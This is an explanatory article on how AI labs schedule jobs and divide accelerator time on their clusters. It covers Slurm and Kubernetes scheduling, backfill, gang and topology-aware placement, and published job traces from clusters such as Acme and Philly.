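# Job scheduling and internal compute allocation in AI lab clusters

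## How a lab's computing time is divided

An AI lab uses job scheduling and internal compute allocation to divide its computing among people and projects. The computing comes from accelerators, which are chips for AI arithmetic such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. Labs keep them in clusters of hundreds or thousands of servers on a fast shared network. Few labs have enough. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating GPUs there "pain and suffering" (Goldman 2026, *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*). The chip designer NVIDIA runs short too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the company, told Goldman that his team mainly complains about its limits on GPU use, and that the chief executive turns down requests because the chips have already gone to customers.

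Labs allocate computing at two levels. Before any job runs, leaders set compute budgets, the amounts they promise to each team or purpose, such as products, experiments or the next large training run. Who sets these budgets varies from lab to lab, and persuasion matters. Catanzaro's group had worked for years on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, but won more resources only when colleagues came to see the models as important to the company. At the second level, software called the scheduler picks which waiting job starts next and on which servers. It does this many times an hour, following rules that administrators write. A leader's promise to a team affects the scheduler only after somebody turns it into a setting in those rules.

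The jobs themselves differ a great deal. The sizes and times below are rough, and they vary between labs.

| Kind of work | Size | Duration | Tolerance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: the main training run of a new model | Thousands of accelerators to tens of thousands or more | Weeks to months | Staff plan the start well ahead; an interruption idles a great many chips |
| Experiments: trials of a method or a small model | One accelerator to several hundred | Minutes to days | Hours, though a researcher is waiting |
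| Evaluation: tests of a model's abilities or behaviour | One accelerator to a few servers | Minutes to hours | Low when a release depends on the result |
| Reinforcement learning: training on scored attempts at tasks, called rollouts | Dozens of accelerators to thousands | Hours to weeks | The start can wait; once the job runs, slow rollouts hold up the learning |
| Serving: answering users | Follows demand | Has no end | Seconds at most |

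Much research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) consists of experiments and evaluations that run as small and medium jobs. Its pace depends on how a cluster schedules these jobs when a very large one needs the same chips.

### Budget, allocation and useful work

A node is one server, usually with four to eight accelerators. A job is a piece of work that a user submits to the cluster, specifying how many accelerators it needs and often a time limit. Usage is commonly measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator held for one hour, whether or not it does useful work, so a job that holds 16 nodes of eight accelerators for a day counts as 3,072 GPU-hours. A quota is the number of accelerators that a team may hold at a given priority, and priority is a job's rank among those waiting to run. On many clusters, a high-priority job can also take accelerators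 from a running job, which engineers call preemption.

An accurate report of how much computing a team got could give its budget, its allocation or its goodput. Suppose a lab has 1,000 accelerators, which provide 168,000 GPU-hours a week, and its leaders promise a tenth of that to one team. The team's budget is 16,800 GPU-hours. Its jobs spend part of the week in the queue and hold accelerators for 12,000 GPU-hours, which is the allocation. One job crashes and loses 2,000 GPU-hours of work done since its last checkpoint, the saved copy from which it can resume. Other jobs hold accelerators for 1,000 GPU-hours while they wait for data. That leaves 9,000 GPU-hours of progress, or goodput.

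### One job through Slurm

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that came out of government supercomputing. According to the *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, a central program manages the queue, and a smaller program on every node starts and monitors the work there.

A researcher writes a short script that states how many nodes the job needs and for how long, and submits it to Slurm with the command *sbatch*. The job enters a partition, a group of nodes that acts as a queue with its own limits on job size, running time and permitted users. In the guide's sample cluster, a partition for debugging allows 30 minutes per job and the main one allows 16 hours. Jobs wait in order of priority. A researcher who checks on a waiting job typically sees the reason "Priority", meaning a higher-priority job is ahead, or "Resources", meaning too few nodes are free. Once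 Slurm assigns the nodes, the script runs on the first of them and launches the parallel parts across the rest.

Slurm keeps a record of each job after it ends. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that prints these records, lists more than a hundred fields, including the user, the account, the partition, the resources assigned, the time limit, the final state, and the times of submission, start and end. A lab can use these to work out how long each team's jobs waited and how many GPU-hours they held. The purpose of the work can be inferred only from the account, the job's name and a free-text comment, which Slurm stores only if administrators have enabled this and which a later command can change. The accuracy of a total for "safety research" drawn from these records therefore depends on how the lab labels its accounts.

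### Backfill, and what happens when users misstate run times

In SchedMD's sample cluster, the main partition has ten nodes, of which three are out of order, three are busy and four are idle. A job that needs six nodes is waiting. In strict priority order, no job behind it could start, and the four idle nodes would stay empty. SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* describes how backfill avoids this. Slurm works out when each waiting job can start, reserves nodes for it, and starts a lower-priority job first only if this does not delay the expected start of any higher-priority job.

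In a hypothetical cluster with eight accelerators per node, four nodes are idle, one running job holds two nodes with three hours left on its time limit, and another holds one node with ten hours left. The six-node job can start in three hours, when the first job's two nodes are free, so Slurm reserves six nodes for it from that time. Until then, the idle nodes represent 96 GPU-hours. If a small job arrives that needs two nodes for two hours, it can run on the idle nodes right away, using 32 of those GPU-hours and finishing an hour before the large job begins.

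Suppose the small job's owner asks for twelve hours instead of two, to be safe. Based on that request, the job would still be using its nodes when the large job is due to start, so Slurm holds it back. If the large job runs for twelve hours, the two-hour job starts fifteen hours after it arrived. Asking for too little is worse for the owner. If the owner had asked for one hour, the job would have started at once, but Slurm would have killed it halfway through unless administrators allowed jobs some time past their limit.

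Other people's overestimates can also delay a job. Suppose the running two-node job has three hours left on its limit but finishes after one. Without backfill, the large job could start then. With backfill, the small job fills the gap until the end of the second hour, so the large job starts an hour later than it could have, though still earlier than its reservation.

Users have reasons to set a job's time limit too low as well as too high. BSC's *Backfill scheduling*, which describes the same technique in the LSF scheduler, points out that jobs with short limits are more likely to fit into a gap. But users usually set limits too high, because they fear losing a job that reaches its limit. *Job Scheduling in High Performance Computing* (2021), a survey, reports that actual run time averages less than 60 per cent of the estimate on many production systems. Inaccurate estimates also make forecasts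 of start times less accurate. *Predicting batch queue job wait times* (2022) found that Slurm's forecasts were too late in 60 per cent of cases on ARCHER2 and 96 per cent on Cirrus, two British supercomputers.

The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate run-time predictions produce better schedules. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) describes experiments on a log of real jobs, using predictions of varying accuracy. With a first-come, first-served queue, predictions with 20 per cent noise gave the best overall result, probably because jobs that finish earlier than predicted open new gaps for short ones. Earlier work cited in *TARE* (2026) found that cautious estimates also protect the reservations of large jobs. *TARE*'s own results show that users' estimates are most valuable for the jobs that consume the most resources. All of this evidence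 comes from scientific computing. Run times in AI research may be harder to predict, since researchers often stop an experiment as soon as it looks unpromising.

Slurm's default settings also need adjusting for long training jobs, because they plan only one day ahead. SchedMD advises planning ahead by at least the length of the longest job the cluster permits, because otherwise some jobs may never start.

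### The same job on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on a node. This design suits web services, where each pod is useful by itself. The blogger helayoty explains in *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36* that the design fails for a job that makes progress only when all its pods are running. The built-in scheduler places each pod independently, according to *Gang scheduling and topology-aware placement for AI training in Kubernetes* (2026) from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Distributed training needs gang scheduling, in which all parts of a job start together or not at all, and several add-ons provide it.

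Kueue is a Kubernetes add-on that manages quotas and queues. On the cloud company Verda's clusters, a user adds a label to a job to name its queue, and Kueue keeps the job suspended, with no pods, until quota is free (*Job queueing (Kueue)*). The label names a local queue, which belongs to one team and is linked to a cluster queue that governs a pool of resources and the limits on their use. According to Kueue's *Concepts*, Kueue first reserves quota for the job, then admits it once any further checks have passed. In Red Hat's version, a controller then creates the pods, and the ordinary Kubernetes scheduler assigns them to nodes. Cluster queues can form a cohort and borrow each other's unused quota. Kueue can evict a borrower's job when the owner needs its quota back.

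A team may have quota for 64 accelerators when the free ones are scattered across the building, so Volcano and KAI Scheduler also handle placement. Kubeflow's *Volcano* page lists group starts, priorities, queues and network-aware placement as features. According to NVIDIA's *KAI Scheduler Integration Guide*, KAI adds bin-packing, which fills partly used nodes before opening empty ones. *Why your Kubernetes scheduler can't handle AI workloads*, from the cloud company Lambda, describes teams that use Kueue to admit jobs and Volcano to place them, although Kueue's *Overview* also lists network-aware placement among its features.

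Kubernetes' own gang scheduling reached beta, the last stage before general release, in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, September 2026). The scheduler now queues a group of pods as one object instead of queuing each pod separately. Users can also configure a job so that all its pods stop together if a more important job displaces any of them. A newer feature, not yet in beta, lets users keep a whole job in one data-centre zone and each of its parts in a single rack. The developers plan to move the core functions to general release in version 1.38.

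### Which labs use which, and who owns the tools

Labs say little about their schedulers. In the best public account, Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training. The three companies did not comment, and the report doesn't identify what they use for other tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI uses another method based on technology from Google, which is probably Kubernetes, a system Google originally developed.

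Organisations choose between Slurm and Kubernetes partly out of habit. Slurm came with queues, time limits, backfill and accounting for large jobs that end, and many organisations have years of scripts and sharing policies written for it. Kubernetes is better at running services that must stay up, and at replacing failed nodes and updating software without a shutdown. Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, from November 2026, describes a split between researchers, who know Slurm, and infrastructure teams, who increasingly work with Kubernetes.

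A lab can also run Slurm and Kubernetes together. Slinky, an open-source project from SchedMD, runs Slurm's programs inside Kubernetes pods, so researchers can keep using Slurm commands while operators manage the cluster with their usual Kubernetes tools. Slinky can also let Slurm schedule ordinary Kubernetes pods. NVIDIA uses the first arrangement every day for large training jobs and for inference (running finished models) that spans several nodes. Some of these clusters have more than 8,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* reports no measurable loss in communication speed between GPUs.

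NVIDIA now owns SchedMD, having announced the purchase in December 2025, and has promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. Five people in AI and supercomputing told Cherney and Nellis of worries that NVIDIA might subtly favour its own hardware, for instance by supporting its new chips in Slurm before those of its rival AMD. They pointed to Bright Computing, which NVIDIA bought in 2022 and whose software, they said, runs worse on other chips without extra work. NVIDIA disputes this. The article reports no instance of such favouritism in Slurm so far, and because the code is open, others could maintain their own version with some effort. The website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) carries a letter about Slurm to Chris Wright and Pete Hegseth, who head the US energy and defence departments.

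NVIDIA has also been giving away software for Kubernetes. In March 2026 it gave the CNCF the driver that Kubernetes uses to assign GPUs (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands*, 2026). In October it released all of Run:ai, its platform for sharing GPUs, as open source (NVIDIA, 2026). The release includes KAI Scheduler and a separate component for dividing quota along an organisation's hierarchy. A month later it open-sourced two more tools, NVKE and NVKR, for managing Kubernetes on GPU clusters. According to Kerner's *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* (2026), NVIDIA does not intend them to replace the mainstream versions of Kubernetes.

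## Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme cluster: what the jobs look like

A few organisations have published traces, which are the job records that their schedulers keep. One of the most detailed traces from a language model developer comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese institute that makes the InternLM models. Its staff and their university colleagues analyse the trace in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

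The trace covers two clusters in a data centre named Acme from March to August 2023. Seren had 2,288 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and a scheduler built on Slurm. The newer cluster, Kalos, had 2,416 and a scheduler built on Kubernetes. The trace contains 1.09 million jobs, of which 684,000 used GPUs. The laboratory was developing models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It served finished models from a separate cluster, so the trace contains no serving jobs.

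The researchers identified each job's type from the division that submitted it and details such as its name. On Kalos, evaluations made up 92.9 per cent of the jobs but used 0.8 per cent of the GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2 per cent of the jobs and used 94.0 per cent of the time. The average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation. Seren's work was more varied, but pretraining still used 69.5 per cent of the GPU time and made up 0.9 per cent of the jobs.

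The median job lasted two minutes on both clusters, largely because of short evaluation jobs. Pretraining jobs were also shorter than one might expect. A training run that lasts for weeks can appear in the record as many separate jobs, because staff restart it after each failure or pause. Fewer than 5 per cent of jobs lasted more than a day.

### Counting jobs and counting GPU-hours

Almost any statistic about a cluster like this depends on whether each job counts equally or in proportion to its GPU-hours. Suppose a cluster runs ten jobs. Nine are evaluations that use one GPU for 20 minutes each, or 3 GPU-hours in total. The tenth is a pretraining job that uses 100 GPUs for ten hours, or 1,000 GPU-hours. Each evaluation waits an hour to start, while the pretraining job starts immediately. Three evaluations crash just before they finish.

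| Statistic | Each job counts equally | Jobs count by GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations' share of the work | 90% | 0.3% |
| Median duration | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Average wait | 54 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Failure rate | 30% | 0.1% |

Both columns are correct. The right-hand column suits a manager who wants to know how the money is spent, but the left-hand column is closer to what most users experience, since nine of the ten jobs waited an hour. If a lab reported only the average wait weighted by GPU-hours, its queue would look almost empty.

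### Why small evaluations waited longest

Large jobs usually wait longer than small ones because the scheduler has to gather more free accelerators. *MLaaS in the Wild*, by Weng, Xiao and colleagues, reports that on Alibaba's PAI cluster the slowest tenth of single-GPU requests waited at least 19 minutes, compared with at least 2.3 hours for multi-GPU requests. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes the same pattern on a university cluster.

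Evaluation jobs waited longest on Acme, although they were the shortest jobs and typically needed fewer than four GPUs. The laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining jobs to minimize their wait, and ran evaluations at a lower priority on the limited capacity left over. Evaluations also arrived in bursts, because the laboratory tested each model checkpoint on around 60 datasets and submitted many of the tests together.

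A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators reserves 980 for pretraining and leaves 20 for everything else. A new checkpoint triggers 60 tests, each needing one accelerator for ten minutes. Together they need 10 GPU-hours, which the whole cluster could provide in 36 seconds. With 20 accelerators, the tests run in three rounds of 20, so the full results take half an hour. If another team has just submitted a batch of the same size, they take an hour.

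Without the reservation, a pretraining job that needs hundreds of GPUs might wait a long time for enough small jobs to finish, and it would wait again after every crash. The researchers also argue that schedulers that depend on preemption do not suit this work, because a large training job loses too much time when it stops and restarts. But developers use evaluations to decide whether to adjust a training run, so delaying them can let a bad run continue.

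Reserving machines for large jobs doesn't have to slow down small ones. On PAI, Alibaba kept its best machines for the most demanding tasks and packed other tasks onto older machines, where several could share a GPU. According to Weng and colleagues, this cut the average wait by 68 per cent for the demanding tasks and by 45 per cent for all tasks. Sharing is harder with language models, which fill much more of a GPU's memory, so the wait for small jobs depends a good deal on how much capacity the lab leaves unreserved.

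Under Acme's rules, a safety team that mostly ran small tests could need well under 1 per cent of the GPU time and still wait longer than anyone else.

### SenseTime's Helios: long waits without a pretraining reserve

Small jobs can also get stuck because of group quotas. In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), Hu, Sun and colleagues analysed six months of job records from Helios, a data centre of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. The records covered four clusters with 6,416 GPUs in total. SenseTime had divided these into 105 virtual clusters, each for one group, and did not let groups exceed their quotas. As a result, some groups' GPUs stood idle while other groups' jobs queued.

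Within each virtual cluster, jobs started in order of arrival and ran until they finished or their owner stopped them. A debugging job that would crash within seconds of starting could therefore wait far longer than that behind long production jobs. On one cluster, three users, about 1 per cent of the total, accounted for more than 70 per cent of the waiting time, though none of them was among the ten heaviest users.

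Hu and colleagues suggested a separate virtual cluster for debugging, with a limit of perhaps two minutes per job. They also designed a scheduler that predicts each job's GPU time from past jobs with similar names, users and sizes, and starts the jobs with the lowest predicted GPU time first. It cut the average time from submission to completion by a factor of up to 6.5. The scheduler ranks jobs by GPU time rather than duration because a short job on hundreds of GPUs can block many small ones.

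### Failed and cancelled jobs

About 40 per cent of Acme's jobs failed, but they used only about 10 per cent of the GPU time, because most failed early. Users cancelled about another 7 per cent, and these jobs used more than 60 per cent of the GPU time. Jobs that ran to completion used 20 to 30 per cent.

These figures don't mean that most of the computing was wasted, because a cancelled training job leaves checkpoints from which a later job can continue. Staff often cancelled jobs because the model was already good enough, its settings were poor, or they wanted to adjust the training after a sudden rise in the model's error. Other jobs had stalled without an error message and held their GPUs until somebody noticed. The scheduler recorded all of these as "cancelled".

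A more recent Japanese project had a similar pattern. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports that cancelled jobs took 73.5 per cent of the GPU time on an 800-GPU cluster used to adapt language models to medicine. The researchers explain that developers commonly set a generous limit on training steps and stop the job once the model no longer improves.

Infrastructure problems caused 11 per cent of job failures on Acme but accounted for 82 per cent of the GPU time that failed jobs had used. Type errors, a common programming mistake, occurred 620 times and accounted for 0.06 per cent of that time. Failures of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, occurred only 54 times but accounted for 30 per cent, because they struck jobs that on average were using 800 GPUs and had been running for more than 14 hours. Heat may have contributed to the infrastructure failures.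 Some well-optimised training jobs left the GPUs so little idle time that the server room warmed by about 5°C, and such failures became much rarer after the laboratory improved its cooling.

### The laboratory's remedies

The laboratory built one system for pretraining and another for evaluation. In pretraining, GPUs normally wait while a checkpoint is saved to remote storage. The new system copies the model's state into the server's ordinary memory, which was mostly empty, and lets training resume while a separate process writes the copy to storage. This reduced the time that checkpointing holds up training by a factor of 3.6 to 58.7, depending on the model. The measurement excludes the background write to storage.

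When a job fails, software filters routine lines out of its logs and compares the rest with known errors. If no rule matches, a language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4, looks for the cause. For suspected hardware faults, the system tests communication between pairs of nodes. It then pairs each node from a failed test with a healthy one to find the faulty node, and restarts the job without it. The researchers estimate that this reduced manual work by about 90 per cent, but they caution that the assessment was not rigorous.

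The evaluation system reduces the time that tests hold GPUs without using them. When the researchers profiled one coding test of a 7-billion-parameter model, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 per cent of the time. Running the generated programs to check them, which needs no GPU, took another 19 per cent. The new system loads the model once per node, so all tests on that node can read it from local memory. It saves the model's answers and frees the GPU, then scores the answers on CPUs. It also uses the known running time of each test to spread the work evenly.

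In a trial with 63 datasets, the full batch of tests finished 1.3 times as fast on one node and 1.8 times as fast on four. The trial measured test speed on a fixed number of nodes, so the effect on waiting times in the shared queue is unknown. The reservation for pretraining stayed in place.

### Acme beside other traces

The earliest trace in the table below comes from Philly, Microsoft's cluster for training neural networks. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study waiting and placement. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses failures on two Meta clusters. The newest and largest trace comes from ASI, a production cluster shared by 81 Alibaba departments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Heterogeneity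 at Hyperscale* and have released the data.

| Cluster | Year of data | Accelerators | Jobs | Median duration | Utilisation | Share of GPU time used by the largest jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | 2017 | 2,490 | 96,260 | 26 minutes | 52% active (mean) | – |
| Helios (SenseTime) | 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | 3.4 minutes (GPU jobs) | 65–90% assigned | About 60% (8 GPUs or more) |
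| PAI (Alibaba) | 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | 23 minutes | 4% active (median) | – |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | 2 minutes | 97% and 99% active (medians) | Over 96% on Kalos (256 GPUs or more) |
| Research clusters (Meta) | Published 2024 | About 24,000 | 4 million | – | 83% and 85% assigned | 12% (about 4,000 GPUs) |
| SAKURAONE (Sakura Internet) | 2024–25 | 800 | – | – | 98% active in jobs on 17–32 nodes, 23% on one node (medians) | 73% (17 nodes, or 136 GPUs, or more) |
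| ASI (Alibaba) | 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million | 5 hours | 93% assigned | – |

The "assigned" column shows the share of accelerators that the scheduler has given to jobs, and the "active" column shows how busy the accelerators are. "Active" can overstate how much of a cluster's capacity is in use, because the usual measure registers only whether a chip is doing anything at all. By that measure, Acme's median GPU was 97 to 99 per cent active. A finer measure, of how much of the chip's processing hardware was at work, gave about 40 per cent.

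The traces also differ in what they count as a job. The medians for Philly and PAI come from Weng and colleagues, who measured instances, the parts into which PAI splits each job. This difference in counting probably also explains why the average request on PAI is 0.7 GPUs in the Acme study but 2.6 in Li and colleagues' study.

The gap in job length between Acme (two minutes) and ASI (five hours) mostly reflects the kind of work each runs. More than half of ASI's workload is serving jobs, which run for as long as users need them, while 93 per cent of the jobs on Kalos were evaluations. The mix can also change within a single project. On SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 to 32 nodes were common from mid-January to early March 2025, and smaller fine-tuning jobs became more common from mid-February. Traces from consecutive months could therefore show very different shares for the largest jobs.

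Utilisation on ASI is uncertain. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) calculates from the released data that jobs demanded 255 million GPU-hours, about 43 per cent of the supply. Li and colleagues report 93 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure unless the two cover different jobs or machines.

### The missing frontier labs

No leading US lab appears to have published a full job trace from the development of its most capable models. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (November 2026) reviews earlier research and names Philly, Helios, PAI and Acme as production traces. Meta's clusters trained some early foundation models but also ran vision research and many other small jobs. ASI excludes the pretraining of the largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters.

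The Acme trace is the closest public view of a language-model lab's whole development process, but it dates from 2023. Acme's researchers listed efficient support for reinforcement learning among their future plans, so the trace is a poor guide to how labs now divide accelerators between reinforcement learning and pretraining. The trace also omits experiments that people never submitted. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* suggests that long queues for multi-GPU jobs may lead frustrated users to request a single GPU instead, so the records would understate what they wanted to run.

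## Microsoft's Philly cluster: starting a job's parts together and close by

The evaluations that waited longest on Acme typically needed only a few GPUs each, but a large training job needs many accelerators at once and runs faster if they are close together on the network. Jeon and colleagues' 2019 study of Microsoft's Philly cluster provides the best-known measurements of the problems these two conditions cause. Since then, the same problems have extended from single nodes to whole racks and even regions.

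### Why all the parts must start at once

In the simplest kind of distributed training, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each step, the accelerators combine their results into one update, and none can begin the next step without it. A 16-GPU job that has only 15 GPUs makes no progress unless its software can adapt to the smaller number. If a model is too large for one accelerator, several each hold a piece of it, so a missing accelerator leaves the model incomplete.

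Two jobs that each need all 16 GPUs in a two-node cluster can deadlock if the scheduler places each part of a job separately. The scheduler may give eight GPUs to each job, and both jobs then hold their eight while waiting for the other eight. The deadlock lasts until somebody cancels a job or a time limit expires. Meanwhile, the scheduler's records show every GPU as allocated.

Gang scheduling prevents the deadlock. The first job gets all 16 GPUs, and the second waits in the queue without holding any.

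The drawback is that accelerators may sit idle while the scheduler gathers enough of them. If a 16-GPU job needs two nodes, and one is free but the other will be busy for three more hours, holding the free node wastes up to 24 GPU-hours, though backfill can recover some of that with short jobs. If the scheduler doesn't hold the node, small jobs may take each node as it becomes free, and the large job may wait indefinitely. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) reports a small simulation in which rules that favoured small or short jobs repeatedly delayed large ones.

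Philly's scheduler collected GPUs for a job as they became free, but only for two or three minutes at a time. If it had not found enough by then, it released the ones it held, waited two minutes and tried again. A failed attempt for a 16-GPU job could therefore leave at most 15 GPUs idle for three minutes, or 0.75 GPU-hours.

Smaller jobs could start in the meantime, and 38 per cent of scheduling decisions took jobs out of order. This can delay a large job that needs whole nodes, because a small job that takes just two GPUs on an empty node makes that node unavailable. But in 85 per cent of the out-of-order decisions that affected jobs of five or more GPUs, the smaller job used idle GPUs without delaying the larger one.

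### Waiting for quota and waiting for nearby GPUs

Jeon and colleagues combined 75 days of scheduler records from late 2017 with the jobs' logs and per-minute hardware measurements. Philly gave each of 14 groups a quota of GPUs and lent unused quota to groups that wanted more. It preempted jobs to reclaim GPUs only when at least 90 per cent of the cluster was in use. Some nodes had two GPUs and others had eight. Nodes in the same rack communicated over fast InfiniBand links, while traffic between racks used slower Ethernet.

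To place a job, the scheduler looked first at the racks with the most free GPUs, and within them at the emptiest nodes. It tried to fit the job onto as few nodes as possible within one rack. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it accepted a more scattered placement.

The researchers distinguished two reasons why jobs waited. Either the group had used up its quota, or it had quota left but the scheduler could not find suitable GPUs, mainly because the free ones were scattered. The table covers jobs that used at least two GPUs and ran for at least a minute.

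| Job size | Waits because the quota was used up | Waits despite unused quota |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 GPUs | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 5–8 GPUs | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| More than 8 GPUs | 2.1% | 97.9% |

About 80 per cent of the total waiting time came from jobs whose group still had unused quota. Preemption could restore a group's quota fairly easily, but Philly had no good way to bring scattered GPUs together. When two-thirds of the GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5 per cent of the nodes were completely empty, and those were in different racks. The 80 per cent may include some delays with other causes, such as waits for GPUs that Philly had lent to another group. Even so, a group with large jobs could stay well within its guaranteed number of GPUs and still have to wait.

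The waits were often short. In one of the largest groups, a quarter of the jobs that used more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, compared with a tenth of single-GPU jobs. The gap would probably have been wider if Philly had started jobs only when it could place their parts close together. Jobs that used more than eight GPUs ran on two to 16 nodes, and those on 16 nodes started much sooner than those on two or four.

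### What spreading a job did to its speed

Jobs that started sooner on scattered GPUs ran more slowly. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, on two GPUs.

| Placement of the two GPUs | Images per second | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Same node | 114.8 | 57.7% |
| Two nodes | 98.0 | 49.6% |
| Two nodes, with other jobs competing for connections inside the nodes | 75.6 | 37.5% |
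| Two nodes, with other jobs competing for the network | 74.1 | 36.5% |

Splitting the job across nodes reduced its speed by 15 per cent, and competition from other jobs reduced the remaining speed by about another 24 per cent. A split job is more likely to face this competition because it usually occupies part of several nodes and shares them with other jobs.

In the records of real jobs, utilisation also fell as jobs were spread over more nodes. Average utilisation for 16-GPU jobs was 44 per cent on two nodes, 41 per cent on four and 29 per cent on eight. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, since the jobs trained different models with different settings. The study also gives a second average of 34 per cent for 16-GPU jobs that had two nodes to themselves, which would make the drop much smaller.

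Jeon and colleagues recommended that schedulers wait longer for good placements. Training jobs run for hours or days, so even a 10 per cent slowdown can add more time than the wait. They also suggested moving small jobs to free whole nodes. A later section covers how to measure and reduce fragmentation.

### Racks as the new unit

On Philly, the fastest connections linked GPUs within a node. In NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in a rack (18 nodes of four GPUs each), so the slower connections are now between racks.

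Keeping a job's parts close together matters a great deal for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialised parts called experts. Developers spread the experts over a group of GPUs, and each piece of text needs only a few experts, so the GPUs in a group constantly send data to one another. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on one of NVIDIA's own models, describes how these groups could end up split across racks. The reinforcement learning software identified nodes by random labels and had no information about which rack each node was in. When a group was split, its traffic fell back from NVLink to the slower InfiniBand network. The developers fixed this by having each node read its rack's NVLink identifier at startup and numbering the GPUs rack by rack. The training software therefore has to put the right parts of a job in each rack, even when the scheduler has chosen the right racks.

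A job that fills a whole rack has no nearby replacement if a node fails. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheduler that gives the main job the 16 best-performing nodes of the 18 in each rack. The other two run less important work and serve as spares. The main job can therefore use 64 of each rack's 72 GPUs, or 89 per cent.

### How users ask for nearby nodes

Slurm's *Topology Guide* describes two main plugins for clusters of this kind. The tree plugin treats the network as a hierarchy of switches, the devices that connect nodes. It finds the lowest switch with enough free nodes beneath it and picks from those nodes. Users can limit how many bottom-level switches a job spans and how long it waits for such a placement, and administrators can cap that wait.

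The block plugin organizes nodes into groups called blocks and tries to limit fragmentation. On the cloud company CoreWeave's clusters, each NVL72 rack is one block. Users can divide a job into equal segments, and Slurm keeps each segment within one block. Slurm 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced for SchedMD in May, also has plugins for ring and three-dimensional grid networks.

On Kubernetes clusters with Kueue, a user can mark placement within one rack or block as "required" or "preferred", according to Kueue's *Topology-Aware Scheduling*. Kueue holds back the job's pods until it has worked out the whole placement, then ties each pod to its assigned place. If a node fails, Kueue tries to replace it and leave the rest of the job where it is. If the job must stay in one rack and already fills it, Kueue can't find a replacement and by default returns the whole job to the queue.

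Kubernetes' own gang scheduling lets a group of pods set a minimum number that must start together. For an eight-pod training job, the minimum is normally eight. Groups can contain other groups, each with its own placement rule. The scheduler considers different data-centre zones and tries the racks within each. It starts nothing unless it can start enough groups to meet every minimum.

Gang scheduling has reached beta but is still off by default. Placement by rack or zone is still in alpha, an earlier test stage, and Kubernetes' developers plan to move it to beta in version 1.38. In the long term, they want Kueue to use the built-in scheduler for both.

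| Tool | What the user can request | If no such placement is free | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm, tree plugin | A maximum number of switches | Waits up to the chosen time, then accepts more switches | Established |
| Slurm, block plugin | Segments that each stay within a block | Waits | Established |
| Kueue | One rack or block, required or preferred | Waits if required; tries a wider area if preferred | Beta, on by default |
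| Kubernetes' own scheduler | One rack or zone for each group | Waits | Gang scheduling in beta, placement in alpha, both off by default |

Google's TPUs raise a slightly different problem, because the chips form a three-dimensional grid and a job needs a slice of a particular shape. Google Cloud divides its Ironwood TPUs into cubes of 4×4×4 chips, or 64 chips on 16 nodes. With fixed slices, a job can run only on nodes that administrators have already configured in exactly the shape it needs. Dynamic slicing, a newer option, uses optical switches to join cubes when the job starts. Two cubes in different places can become a single 4×4×8 slice within seconds, so a large job no longer needs neighbouring racks. Larger slices consist of whole cubes, however, and a job that needs 64 chips or fewer must still fit inside one cube. Two cubes with 32 free chips each therefore cannot provide a 64-chip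 slice. Kueue can request slices automatically, as Google Cloud's *Schedule dynamic slices with Kueue and TAS* explains.

### A placement on two racks

For example, two NVL72 racks with 36 nodes in total might have 12 free nodes in rack A and 10 in rack B. With 22 nodes free, a training job that needs 16 nodes, or 64 GPUs, could start at once if only the number of free nodes mattered. Under Slurm's block plugin, as CoreWeave sets it up, whether the job can start also depends on the segment size.

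| Segment size | Nodes from rack A | Nodes from rack B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | – | – | Waits until one rack has 16 free nodes |
| 16 | – | – | Waits until one rack has 16 free nodes |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Starts now, with each half in one rack |
| 1 | 12, for example | 4 | Starts now, with no control over the split |

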